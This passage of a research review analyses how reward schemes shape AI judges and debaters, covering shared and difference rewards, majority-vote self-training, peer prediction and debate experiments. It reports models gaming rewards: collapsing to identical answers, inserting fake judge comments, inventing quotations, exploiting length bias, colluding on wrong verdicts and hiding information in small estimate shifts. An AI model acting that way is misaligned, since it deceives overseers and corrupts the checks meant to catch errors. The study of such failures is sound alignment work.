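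That makes this some of the best evidence that a more specific reward can teach language models to use one another's evidence. But the models were choosing an option together, and nobody tested them as judges of other models' work. The reward would be hard to calculate for judges. If one judge reports that a proof's fourth step is doubtful, there is no table for looking up how far that should change the other judges' minds. A developer could instead train the habit on simple tasks, as Chen and colleagues did, and hope that it carries over to harder ones.

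### What it costs to measure a contribution

When judges vote separately, calculating each judge's contribution takes very little computation. The votes and the answer key are on record, so a program can replace any vote and recount. Contributions to a combined list of claims also take very little computation. Even the Shapley value requires scoring only 16 subsets for a panel of four and 256 for a panel of eight.

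Discussion makes the measurement much harder, because removing a judge's final vote doesn't remove its influence on the other judges. Suppose one judge finds the decisive error and persuades the other two. All three vote correctly, so changing any single vote wouldn't change the verdict, and each judge earns a difference reward of zero. In the straw-poll procedure described earlier, honest judges always end with a unanimous vote, so a panel of three would never learn anything from a difference reward on final votes. Applying the reward to the reports in the poll would fix that, since a changed report can still change the verdict.

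In a free discussion, the developer would have to rerun the whole exchange without the member in question. A panel of four then needs five discussions per question for difference rewards and 15 for Shapley values. With a panel of eight, Shapley values need 255. Models don't give the same answers each time, so one rerun gives only a noisy estimate. A trained critic can predict the result without a rerun. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that the critic's errors don't bias the average update as long as its input excludes the output of the member being trained, but an inaccurate critic leaves the training signal noisy.

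The Shapley value can also change what the members learn. When coin flips replace absent judges, a right vote in the three-judge example averages 0.47 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.42 under the shared reward. The increase comes from imaginary panels in which the other members are guessing. It does no harm here because voting honestly is best in either case. Under a rule such as unanimity, where the best vote depends on what the others do, it might teach a judge to vote well in the imaginary panels rather than the real one. Ben-Gal and Tong showed that the problem disappears if absent members follow their own usual behaviour instead of a fixed default.

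All these rewards still depend on the grader. If the grader is another model, a difference reward measures how much a member changed that model's assessment, so a judge that learns to exploit the grader's errors receives the whole benefit. Under a shared reward, this would be harder to learn because teammates who did nothing to earn the reward would receive it too. More precise credit helps members learn faster whatever the grader rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake.

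## When do shared rewards lead members to settle on a wrong answer together?

Members of a panel can settle on a wrong answer together when it earns them a higher reward than the right one. If a reliable answer key grades their shared verdict, a wrong verdict can't earn more, because it lowers every member's reward. The judges may still get stuck in a bad habit, such as always voting "safe", but they would all get a higher reward by giving it up together. If their reward depends on agreeing, or on a grader they can fool, they may have no reason to give it up.

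Most of the experimental evidence comes from an extreme case, in which a single model learns to agree with itself on mathematics and science questions, and very little comes from models that judge other models' work.

### What makes an error pay

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and share a reward for their majority verdict. The grader is another model, also right 70% of the time. If the judges can't predict the grader's mistakes, they still do best by being right, because a right verdict earns the reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. Honest judges reach the right verdict 78.4% of the time, so they earn an average of 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61 per question.

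If the judges can predict what the grader will accept, perhaps because it approves any solution written in a confident tone, they can earn a reward of 1 on every question by giving that answer. The panel's accuracy then falls from 78.4% to 70%. So the grader's mistakes give the judges a shared reason to answer wrongly only if the judges can predict those mistakes. If the grader were right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would make the panel more accurate.

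Judges rewarded for agreeing with the panel's verdict can raise their reward without fooling a grader. Three judges who always say "safe" each earn 1 per question, while honest judges average 0.79. But no single judge gains by switching alone, because if it always says "safe" while the other two stay honest, it matches the verdict only 71% of the time.

A small common bias changes this. Suppose each of the other two judges ignores its evidence and says "safe" on a fraction *q* of questions, and the third judge has seen "unsafe". It fails to match the verdict only when both of the others give the opposite answer. The probability of that is

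- 0.21 + 0.42*q* + 0.37*q*² if it votes "unsafe", and
- 0.37 × (1 − *q*)² if it votes "safe".

The two are equal when *q* is about 14%. Above that, the third judge does better by always saying "safe", which gives the others more reason to do the same. A shared verdict reward with an answer key has no such tipping point. Under that reward, the third judge's vote changes the verdict only when the others split, and when they do, its own evidence is still its best guide for any *q* below 100%.

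Training on an agreement reward can amplify a bias the judges already share, even if they never communicate or plan to agree. Models with similar training are likely to share some biases. In Hung and Plott's experiment, people paid to match the majority also often followed one another. A member that notices the problem gets no reward for telling the developer, and in *Avalon-M1* reports to outsiders became rarer during training on a shared reward.

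### Training a model to agree with itself

The clearest test of an agreement reward is *majority-vote reinforcement learning*. A model answers the same question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The panel members are samples from one model, so they share all their parameters and can coordinate more easily than separate judges could.

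Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model, with 32 attempts per question. It worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked about as high as when it was trained with an answer key, roughly double its accuracy before training.

On DAPO, the third and most difficult set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, since identical answers always match the majority.

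Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, and the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel with friction, and the model derived the right formula. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer, and it earned the full reward because all its other attempts also said 0.

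Training can't easily undo such a habit, because attempts that all earn the same reward give the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

### How a majority grows

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) works out how training changes the probability that a model answers a single question correctly, treating all wrong answers as one. The model makes an odd number of attempts. Training makes the right answer more likely if most attempts are right, and the wrong answer more likely if most are wrong. If all attempts agree, nothing changes.

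With three attempts, the probabilities are the same as for three independent judges:

| Probability of the right answer | Training favours the right answer | Training favours the wrong answer | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 37.0% |
| 90% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 73.0% |

For three attempts, their equation simplifies to

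rate of change of *p* = √2 × *η* × *p*² × (1 − *p*)² × (2*p* − 1),

where *η* is the learning rate. Only the last factor can be negative, so *p* rises towards 1 if it starts above one half and falls towards 0 if it starts below. Exactly one half is a balance point, but an unstable one, because any small deviation grows.

This explains how agreement training can raise accuracy without any information about the truth. In the earlier example that mixed ordinary and misleading questions, agreement training would raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to 100% on the ordinary ones and lower it from 30% to 0% on the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%, the accuracy that a very large panel approaches by voting. In effect, each judge learns to give the majority's answer and loses the right answers it occasionally gave on misleading questions.

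The threshold of one half depends on treating all wrong answers as one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when there are many possible answers, the most likely one takes over, whether it is right or wrong. A right answer with a probability of 40% can therefore win if each wrong answer is less likely than that. Judges who choose between "safe" and "unsafe" don't have this advantage, because there is only one wrong answer.

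### Learning from another model's majority

Yang and colleagues proposed having two models label questions for each other. Each model earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the other's most common answer. If both learn at the same rate, they converge on the right answer when their starting probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1, and on the wrong answer when the sum is less than 1.

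Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and another has the opposite strengths. Each would end up with 50% accuracy if it learned from its own majority answer. If they learned from each other, both would reach 100%, because their probabilities of being right add up to 1.1 on every question, which is above the threshold of 1. But if one model starts at 60% and the other at 30%, the sum is only 0.9 and both converge on the wrong answer, although the first would have reached the right one alone. If the two models are equally likely to be right on every question, each must be right more than half the time, just as it would alone, so learning from each other helps only when they differ.

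In the experiments, models from two families (Qwen and Llama) trained in pairs on mathematics problems, and one member of each pair saw reworded versions of the questions. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Before training | Own majority | Other model's majority | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
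| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Models that learned from each other had only a small lead over models trained on the answer key, and Qwen2.5-7B did better with the answer key on all three mathematics tests. The comparison with models trained on their own majority answers is more important. By the end of training, this self-labelling had collapsed, and the two larger models were about 22 percentage points more accurate on one mathematics test if they had learned from each other instead.

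Diversity seems to account for much of this. At the end of training, the two models' majorities agreed on 79.8% of questions when the models came from the same family, 68.4% when they came from different families, and 60.4% when one also saw rephrased questions. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less gained more. A single model can get some of the benefit too. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote accuracy stayed stable when the label came from a rephrased version of the question, but fell sharply under ordinary majority-vote training.

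### Why wrong votes often do little harm

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that agreement training sometimes corrects a wrong majority, which it could never do if training on one question didn't affect answers to others. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own majority votes and tested it on difficult problems not used in training. Before training, the majority was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

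This happens because all the questions share one set of parameters. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions, and any one question contributes less than 1% of the resulting change in its own answer. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

Wrong labels therefore matter only if their effects add up. Suppose a fraction *ε* of the *B* questions in a batch have wrong labels, and the errors are as large as the true updates. Let *ρ*ₑ be the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and *ρ* the average alignment between the true updates. The size of the sideways push, relative to the true update, is then the square root of

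*ε* × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*).

Larger batches cancel unrelated errors but not shared ones. With 30% wrong labels, *ρ* = 0.02 and unrelated errors (*ρ*ₑ = 0), the sideways push is 22% of the true update for a batch of 256 questions and 6% for 4,096. If the errors are as closely aligned as the true updates (*ρ*ₑ = 0.02), the push is 35% for 256 questions and still 30% for 4,096.

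Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same answers in different ways. In the table, an alignment of 1 means the reward, on average, changes the model in the same direction as an answer key would, and a negative value means it works against the answer key.

| Source of errors | Answers scored wrongly | Alignment with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Mistakes that follow a rule about length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
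| More mistakes of the same kind | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.) The rule marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, and it did far more damage than random mistakes at the same error rate.

The match with an answer key holds for individual training steps but not for whole runs. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, single answers were 23.7 percentage points more accurate, close to the 26.2-point gain from training on an answer key. The accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers rose only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points with the answer key. This fits the earlier analysis, in which training for agreement mostly raises individual answers to the accuracy of the vote.

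### When does agreement training collapse?

A habit of answering 0 to everything pushes every answer the same way, so the errors can't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues expect agreement training to fail when mistakes are shared like this or when training repeats questions so often that errors accumulate. Some of the collapses fit this prediction. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions, 64 at a time, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after 500 steps, having seen each question about 31 times. But performance can also fall without repetition. On DAPO, Shafayat's model passed its peak before finishing one pass through the data, after at most 9,600 of the 17,398 questions.

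That model also used only 16 questions per step. In Wilson's main model, the true signal began to outweigh the noise at roughly 40 to 50 questions, though this may differ for other models. Wilson's own run lasted 20 steps, or 5,120 questions, and may have ended before a collapse.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialized in mathematics kept improving under majority-vote rewards. A general Llama model failed at first, but improved after further training on mathematical text and worked solutions. Agreement is a useful stand-in for truth only while the model's majority answer is usually right and its mistakes have little in common. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of questions with known answers is enough to detect when performance peaks and stop training there.

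AI judges may be a harder case. A judge that prefers long answers, or leans towards answering "safe", makes the same kind of mistake across many items. Larger batches don't remove these errors, and a judge can satisfy an agreement reward by following its bias every time. No experiment described here tested this directly.

### Which answer wins a close race?

When two answers are almost equally common, chance decides between them. In *The Race Is Decided Early!* (November 2026), Hwang, Park and colleagues calculated the odds before training. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted a question as locked in once one option reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 locked-in questions, and the answer did not change on any of them.

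In the simplest version of the theory, each answer's probability can change without directly affecting the evidence for the others. The runner-up then wins if the random noise from the first few votes exceeds the leader's head start. The noise is proportional to the square root of the step size, so training in smaller steps makes the leader more likely to win, which helps only if the leader is right. If a runner-up has a 30% chance of winning, steps a quarter as large reduce it to about 15%.

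In a real network, an update to one answer also changes the others, which can favour the runner-up. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to simulate how the answers would compete. Their simulation used no actual outcomes, but it predicted whether the leading answer would win clearly better than a statistical model fitted to those outcomes. The leading answer won 83% of the time with training on each question alone, but only 68% with training on 64 questions together, because early winners on some questions pushed others towards the same option.

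The method covers only single-token answers, such as a letter, and the researchers did not settle whether it extends to longer reasoning. A judge's final "safe" or "unsafe" could qualify if the judge answered without reasoning first. A developer with few known answers could then use them on the questions where no answer has yet won out.

### Paying for information instead of agreement

Peer prediction also works without an answer key, but it rewards a judge for how much its reports help predict its peers' reports, not simply for matching them. If every judge always says "safe", the reports match perfectly, but knowing one judge's report doesn't help predict another's.

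Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score that builds on work by the computer scientist Yuqing Kong. Take two judges and a batch of questions, and count how often

- both say "safe" (*a*),
- only the first says "safe" (*b*),
- only the second says "safe" (*c*), and
- both say "unsafe" (*d*).

The *determinant* of these counts is *ad* − *bc*. It is large when the judges' answers vary together and zero when one judge's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The method splits the batch in half, calculates a determinant for each half, and rewards the judge with the product of the two. With more than two judges, it adds up the products for all of a judge's peers.

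Suppose half the work is safe and each judge is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. As shares instead of counts, *a* and *d* are each 0.29 and *b* and *c* are each 0.21, so the determinant is 0.29² − 0.21² = 0.04. The table shows what happens if one judge reports differently while its peer stays honest.

| What the judge reports | Determinant | Product of two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evidence | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
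| Its own evidence, reversed on a random 10% of questions | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| "Safe" every time, or a coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of its evidence | −0.040 | 0.0016 |

Honesty is a judge's best strategy, whatever its peers do, if there are at least two judges and four questions, the questions are similar in kind, each judge applies a single rule to all of them, and the judges' evidence is independent conditional on the true answer. Honesty is strictly better than the alternatives only if the peers' reports contain information.

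Two weaknesses remain even when these conditions hold. A judge that always reports the opposite of its evidence earns as much as an honest one, so a developer needs a few known answers to tell them apart. And if all the judges always say "safe", they earn zero and no judge can earn more by changing alone, so judges that reach this *uninformative equilibrium* in training may stay there. It is still less attractive than under an agreement reward, where it earns the maximum.

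### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues applied the score to three models with about seven billion parameters each, which judged whether answers to exam questions were correct. The method repeatedly adjusts the probabilities the models assign to each verdict, without retraining them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the majority's accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broader exam, it was 70.7% compared with 60.0%. On GPQA, a much harder test, the method again did best, but the majority's accuracy was only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

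The weakest judge on ARC-Challenge improved from 57.2% to 86.2%, and all three judges finished within about a percentage point of each other. We would expect this if the weaker judges learned to predict the strongest, which started at 82.9%. The experiment didn't include a comparison that rewarded the same three judges simply for agreeing, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the determinant.

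In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) measure information differently, using a small model they call the expert. The expert estimates how likely a peer's answer is before and after reading the answer being scored. The more the answer raises that probability, the higher its score. This is the same calculation the previous section used for the value of a message, with the peer's answer in place of the correct option, so no one needs to know the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts.

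To test the score in training, the researchers first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer deceptively, then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from an ordinary judge model with seven billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, judge models were worse than chance at recognizing deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

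However, the participants were four copies of one model, and only one had instructions to deceive. A lone liar among honest copies is the easiest case, because the liar's answers don't help predict the honest copies' answers. The theorems likewise cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a model whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same document, rather than which is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognizes plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognizes, minus 1. If it recognizes 80% of matching pairs and 70% of mismatched pairs, for example, the score is 0.5. A participant that only distorts what it knows can't raise the true amount of shared information. When Robertson and Koyejo rewrote responses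 to try to fool the method, it still ranked faithful pairs above problematic ones 70–77% of the time, compared with 54–67% for ordinary judges.

### What if the judges' mistakes aren't independent?

Robertson and Koyejo note an important exception. Participants can add something that their responses share but that says nothing useful about the source. For judges, this could be a superficial cue such as a confident tone. Suppose half of all solutions sound confident, regardless of whether they are safe. If two judges call the confident ones "safe" and the rest "unsafe", their reports always match but still vary between solutions, so the determinant is 0.25 instead of the 0.04 from honest reports. Multiplying the determinants from the two halves of the questions then gives 39 times the reward for honest reports. If a judge's peer uses the cue on more than about 14% of questions, the judge does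 better by using it every time. The simple agreement reward has the same threshold.

Judges can also make the same mistakes without switching to a cue. Running them separately doesn't remove errors that come from shared training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that their three judges are independent because they run separately, but two of them are based on Qwen models. Even Kohli's nine judges, which came from seven model families, had an error correlation of 0.39.

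Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and have that error correlation are both right on 57.2% of questions and both wrong on 17.2%, so *a* and *d* are 0.372 and *b* and *c* are 0.128. The determinant is 0.122, three times as high as for independent judges of the same accuracy.

The score can then discourage checking. Suppose one judge can replace its first impression with a careful check that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of its peer's. Its determinant falls from 0.122 to 0.06, and its reward falls by about three quarters. If both judges checked carefully, they would be more accurate, but the determinant would be only 0.09, so they would receive smaller rewards than for reporting the impressions they share.

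A developer can measure this problem with a sample of questions whose answers are known. If the judges err independently, the determinant computed on only the unsafe work should be about zero, because the correct answer is always the same and nothing else links the judges' answers. In the example with correlated errors, it would be 0.082, exactly the amount by which shared mistakes raised the overall determinant.

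## Should debaters be paid for winning or for the judge being right?

Rewarding debaters for winning encourages them to expose each other's mistakes, but it also encourages a critic to attack correct solutions. Rewarding both debaters when the judge reaches the right verdict removes the incentive to attack correct solutions, provided the grader knows which verdicts are right. Without an answer key, rewarding both debaters when the judge accepts an answer encourages them to work together to persuade the judge. Nobody appears to have trained the same debaters under both rewards, though one experiment at Google DeepMind comes close.

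### Why make debaters opponents?

The original proposal rewards debaters for winning. A debater that notices an error in its opponent's argument and says nothing gives up a chance to win, and the two debaters can't raise their total reward by cooperating.

Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how paying debaters to win could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. Alice therefore does best to give the right total at the start.

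The method works only if Bob wants to find the error. If he also earned a reward when the judge accepted Alice's total, he could stay silent or point to a half that she had counted correctly.

Irving and colleagues proved that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. They also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, who saw only six. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. But the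 debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible games, and they couldn't lie about a pixel, so the test shows that honesty had an advantage in this game but doesn't show that rewarding debaters for winning teaches them to be honest.

The researchers considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest. But they noted that nobody has a definition of honesty that a grader could apply in advance, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together.

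Win rewards have their own difficulties in training. Irving and colleagues warn that two honest debaters might forget how to point out lies, so that one could go back to lying and win for a while. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in a more elaborate form of debate and found that the incentives still went wrong, although the rewards followed the theory closely. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first experiment in which training debaters to win made the judge more accurate. Those debaters answered reading-comprehension questions and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

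### The case for a shared reward

If both debaters receive a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a debater that misleads the judge lowers its own reward as much as its opponent's. Each debater should therefore report what it has found, including evidence against its own side, and concede when the other is right. McLennan's result supports this reasoning by showing that the best joint strategy under a shared verdict reward is always an equilibrium.

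An example shows where the argument depends on the grader. Suppose a generator writes solutions that are right 70% of the time. On its own, the judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 50% of the wrong ones. A critic can stay silent, point out real errors, or attack every solution. Pointing out real errors reduces the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions to 10%. Attacking every solution does the same, but also reduces acceptance of right ones to 60%. The table shows the critic's average reward.

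| What the critic does | Win reward | Shared reward for a right verdict | Shared reward for an accepted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Points out real errors | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Attacks every solution | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

A critic rewarded for winning does best by attacking everything. If the reward depends on whether the verdict matches an answer key, the critic does best by pointing out real errors. If both debaters are rewarded when a solution is accepted, it does best by staying silent. Without an answer key, a developer can reward only winning or acceptance, and rewarding winning at least gives the critic a reason to look for errors.

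Even with a perfect answer key, the generator needs a reward for its own accuracy. Under the shared reward, it could write obvious nonsense, the judge would correctly reject it, and both debaters would earn 1. The shared reward suits only the critic, or debaters who argue about an answer that neither of them wrote.

A debater that wants a right verdict can also use the debate for other purposes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a form of debate in which one side estimates a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge overrules an estimate only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. The estimating side can therefore shift its estimates slightly without losing, and use the shifts to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.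 Neither a win reward nor a shared verdict reward discourages this, because the verdict stays the same. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over several rounds.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives another theoretical argument for cooperation. It models debaters that don't know what the judge will find convincing and have to learn it from past verdicts. On some problems, opposed debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Presumably this is because a critic that wants to win has no reason to make an argument just to find out how the judge will react. But nobody in the model tells the debaters which of their answers were right. The theory also assumes debaters that cooperate to find the truth, without providing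 a reward that would produce them.

### Training a generator against a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested a win reward on mathematics problems. In their experiment without a critic, described earlier, the generator learned to persuade the judge and its accuracy eventually fell. They then added a critic, using one Gemini model with different prompts for the two roles. The model could reason privately before writing. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed the same throughout training. It read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was correct. Each side earned its share of the judge's votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

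| What determined the generator's reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Stayed about the same |
| The answer key | 77.3% | Stayed about the same |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The stability after the peak may be more useful in practice, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

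Without a critic, the generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Debate made training slower, partly because only half of each batch taught the model to write solutions. The critic also seemed to need training, since in preliminary experiments a fixed critic did no better than no critic. This is not settled, because Kenton and colleagues cite another study in which critiques improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. That study imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts.

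The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning first and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much easier to fool, but letting the generator reply to the critique recovered most of the lost accuracy. A reply did not help the normal judge.

### An honest critic that earns more by winning

Kenton and colleagues first told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer. In another version of the prompt, they asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. The critic often conceded early on but rarely did later. It found steps the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations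 from the solution.

The rewards explain this. A critic that confirms a correct solution helps its opponent win and earns almost nothing, whatever its instructions say.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long answers. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every question, and Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they might also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

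The researchers nevertheless accept a critic that lies, comparing it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They care whether the generator has learned to be right, because after training they keep only its first answer and discard the critique.

In the earlier example, if the critic attacks everything, the judge accepts 60% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so being right raises the generator's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. With a silent critic, being right raises it by only 40. The dishonest critic therefore gives the generator a stronger incentive to be accurate, even though it lowers the accuracy of the verdicts from 78% to 69%.

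In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the generator similarly became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. The results may have differed because the model had nearly mastered its problems before training began.

This defence of a lying critic doesn't apply to a panel whose verdicts people intend to use. A hospital that asks AI judges whether a diagnosis is correct needs an accurate verdict, and a critic that attacks every diagnosis makes the verdict less accurate.

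A win reward also can't guarantee that the debaters oppose each other. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate produces accurate verdicts only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that already shared a goal of their own could collude to fool the judge despite the reward, so the researchers recommend starting with models that don't yet collude.

### Paying the critic when the judge is right

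In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. They compared rewarding the critic when its own assessment of the solution was correct with rewarding it when it convinced the judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions as well as refuting wrong ones.

Under the first reward, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. Under the second, its reward increased only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's decisions may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its decisions too rarely.

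This is the closest available test of a shared verdict reward in a debate, although neither the generator nor the judge was learning from it. The result fits the earlier findings on large panels, where one member's answer seldom changes the verdict. Suppose the judge follows the critic on 10% of questions and ignores it on the rest. A critic rewarded for the verdict then gains only 0.1 on average by giving the right assessment instead of the wrong one, compared with 1 if it is rewarded for its own assessment.

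Kenton and colleagues caution that the two rewards aren't directly comparable, and they didn't train a generator against either critic, so we don't know whether a truthful critic would produce a better generator than an adversarial one. Still, a developer with an answer key might do better to reward the critic for the accuracy of its own assessments and use it as a judge than to teach it to persuade a weaker judge.

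### Can the judge make use of a critic?

A critic can improve the verdict only if the judge uses its criticisms well, however the critic is rewarded. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only the proposer's defence.

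The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
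| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic made these judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less of its own checking after reading the critic's argument. It tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair.

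A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability that the judge must have. The more capable judges also had the more useful critics, and there were too few pairs to show which explanation is right.

These critics could agree with a solution and were not rewarded for defeating it. A judge that repeats objections without testing them would probably be much less accurate if the critic had learned to attack every solution.

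### Would several judges be harder to fool?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares single judges with groups. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges, including 507 people across all the experiments, chose a claim before and after reading the debate. The weighted votes gave more weight to more confident judges.

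| Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Several people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |

All three improvements for people were statistically significant, but neither improvement for the AI panels was. The AI judges began near 50% accuracy because the researchers had instructed some of them to hold false beliefs about the topic and others to hold true ones. Without those instructions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

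Discussion among the judges after the debate didn't help human judges and sometimes made AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the copies could disagree at the end, members of a correct minority gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while members of a wrong minority switched to it 17.7% of the time. But in panels of seven judges that mixed five models and various personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion.

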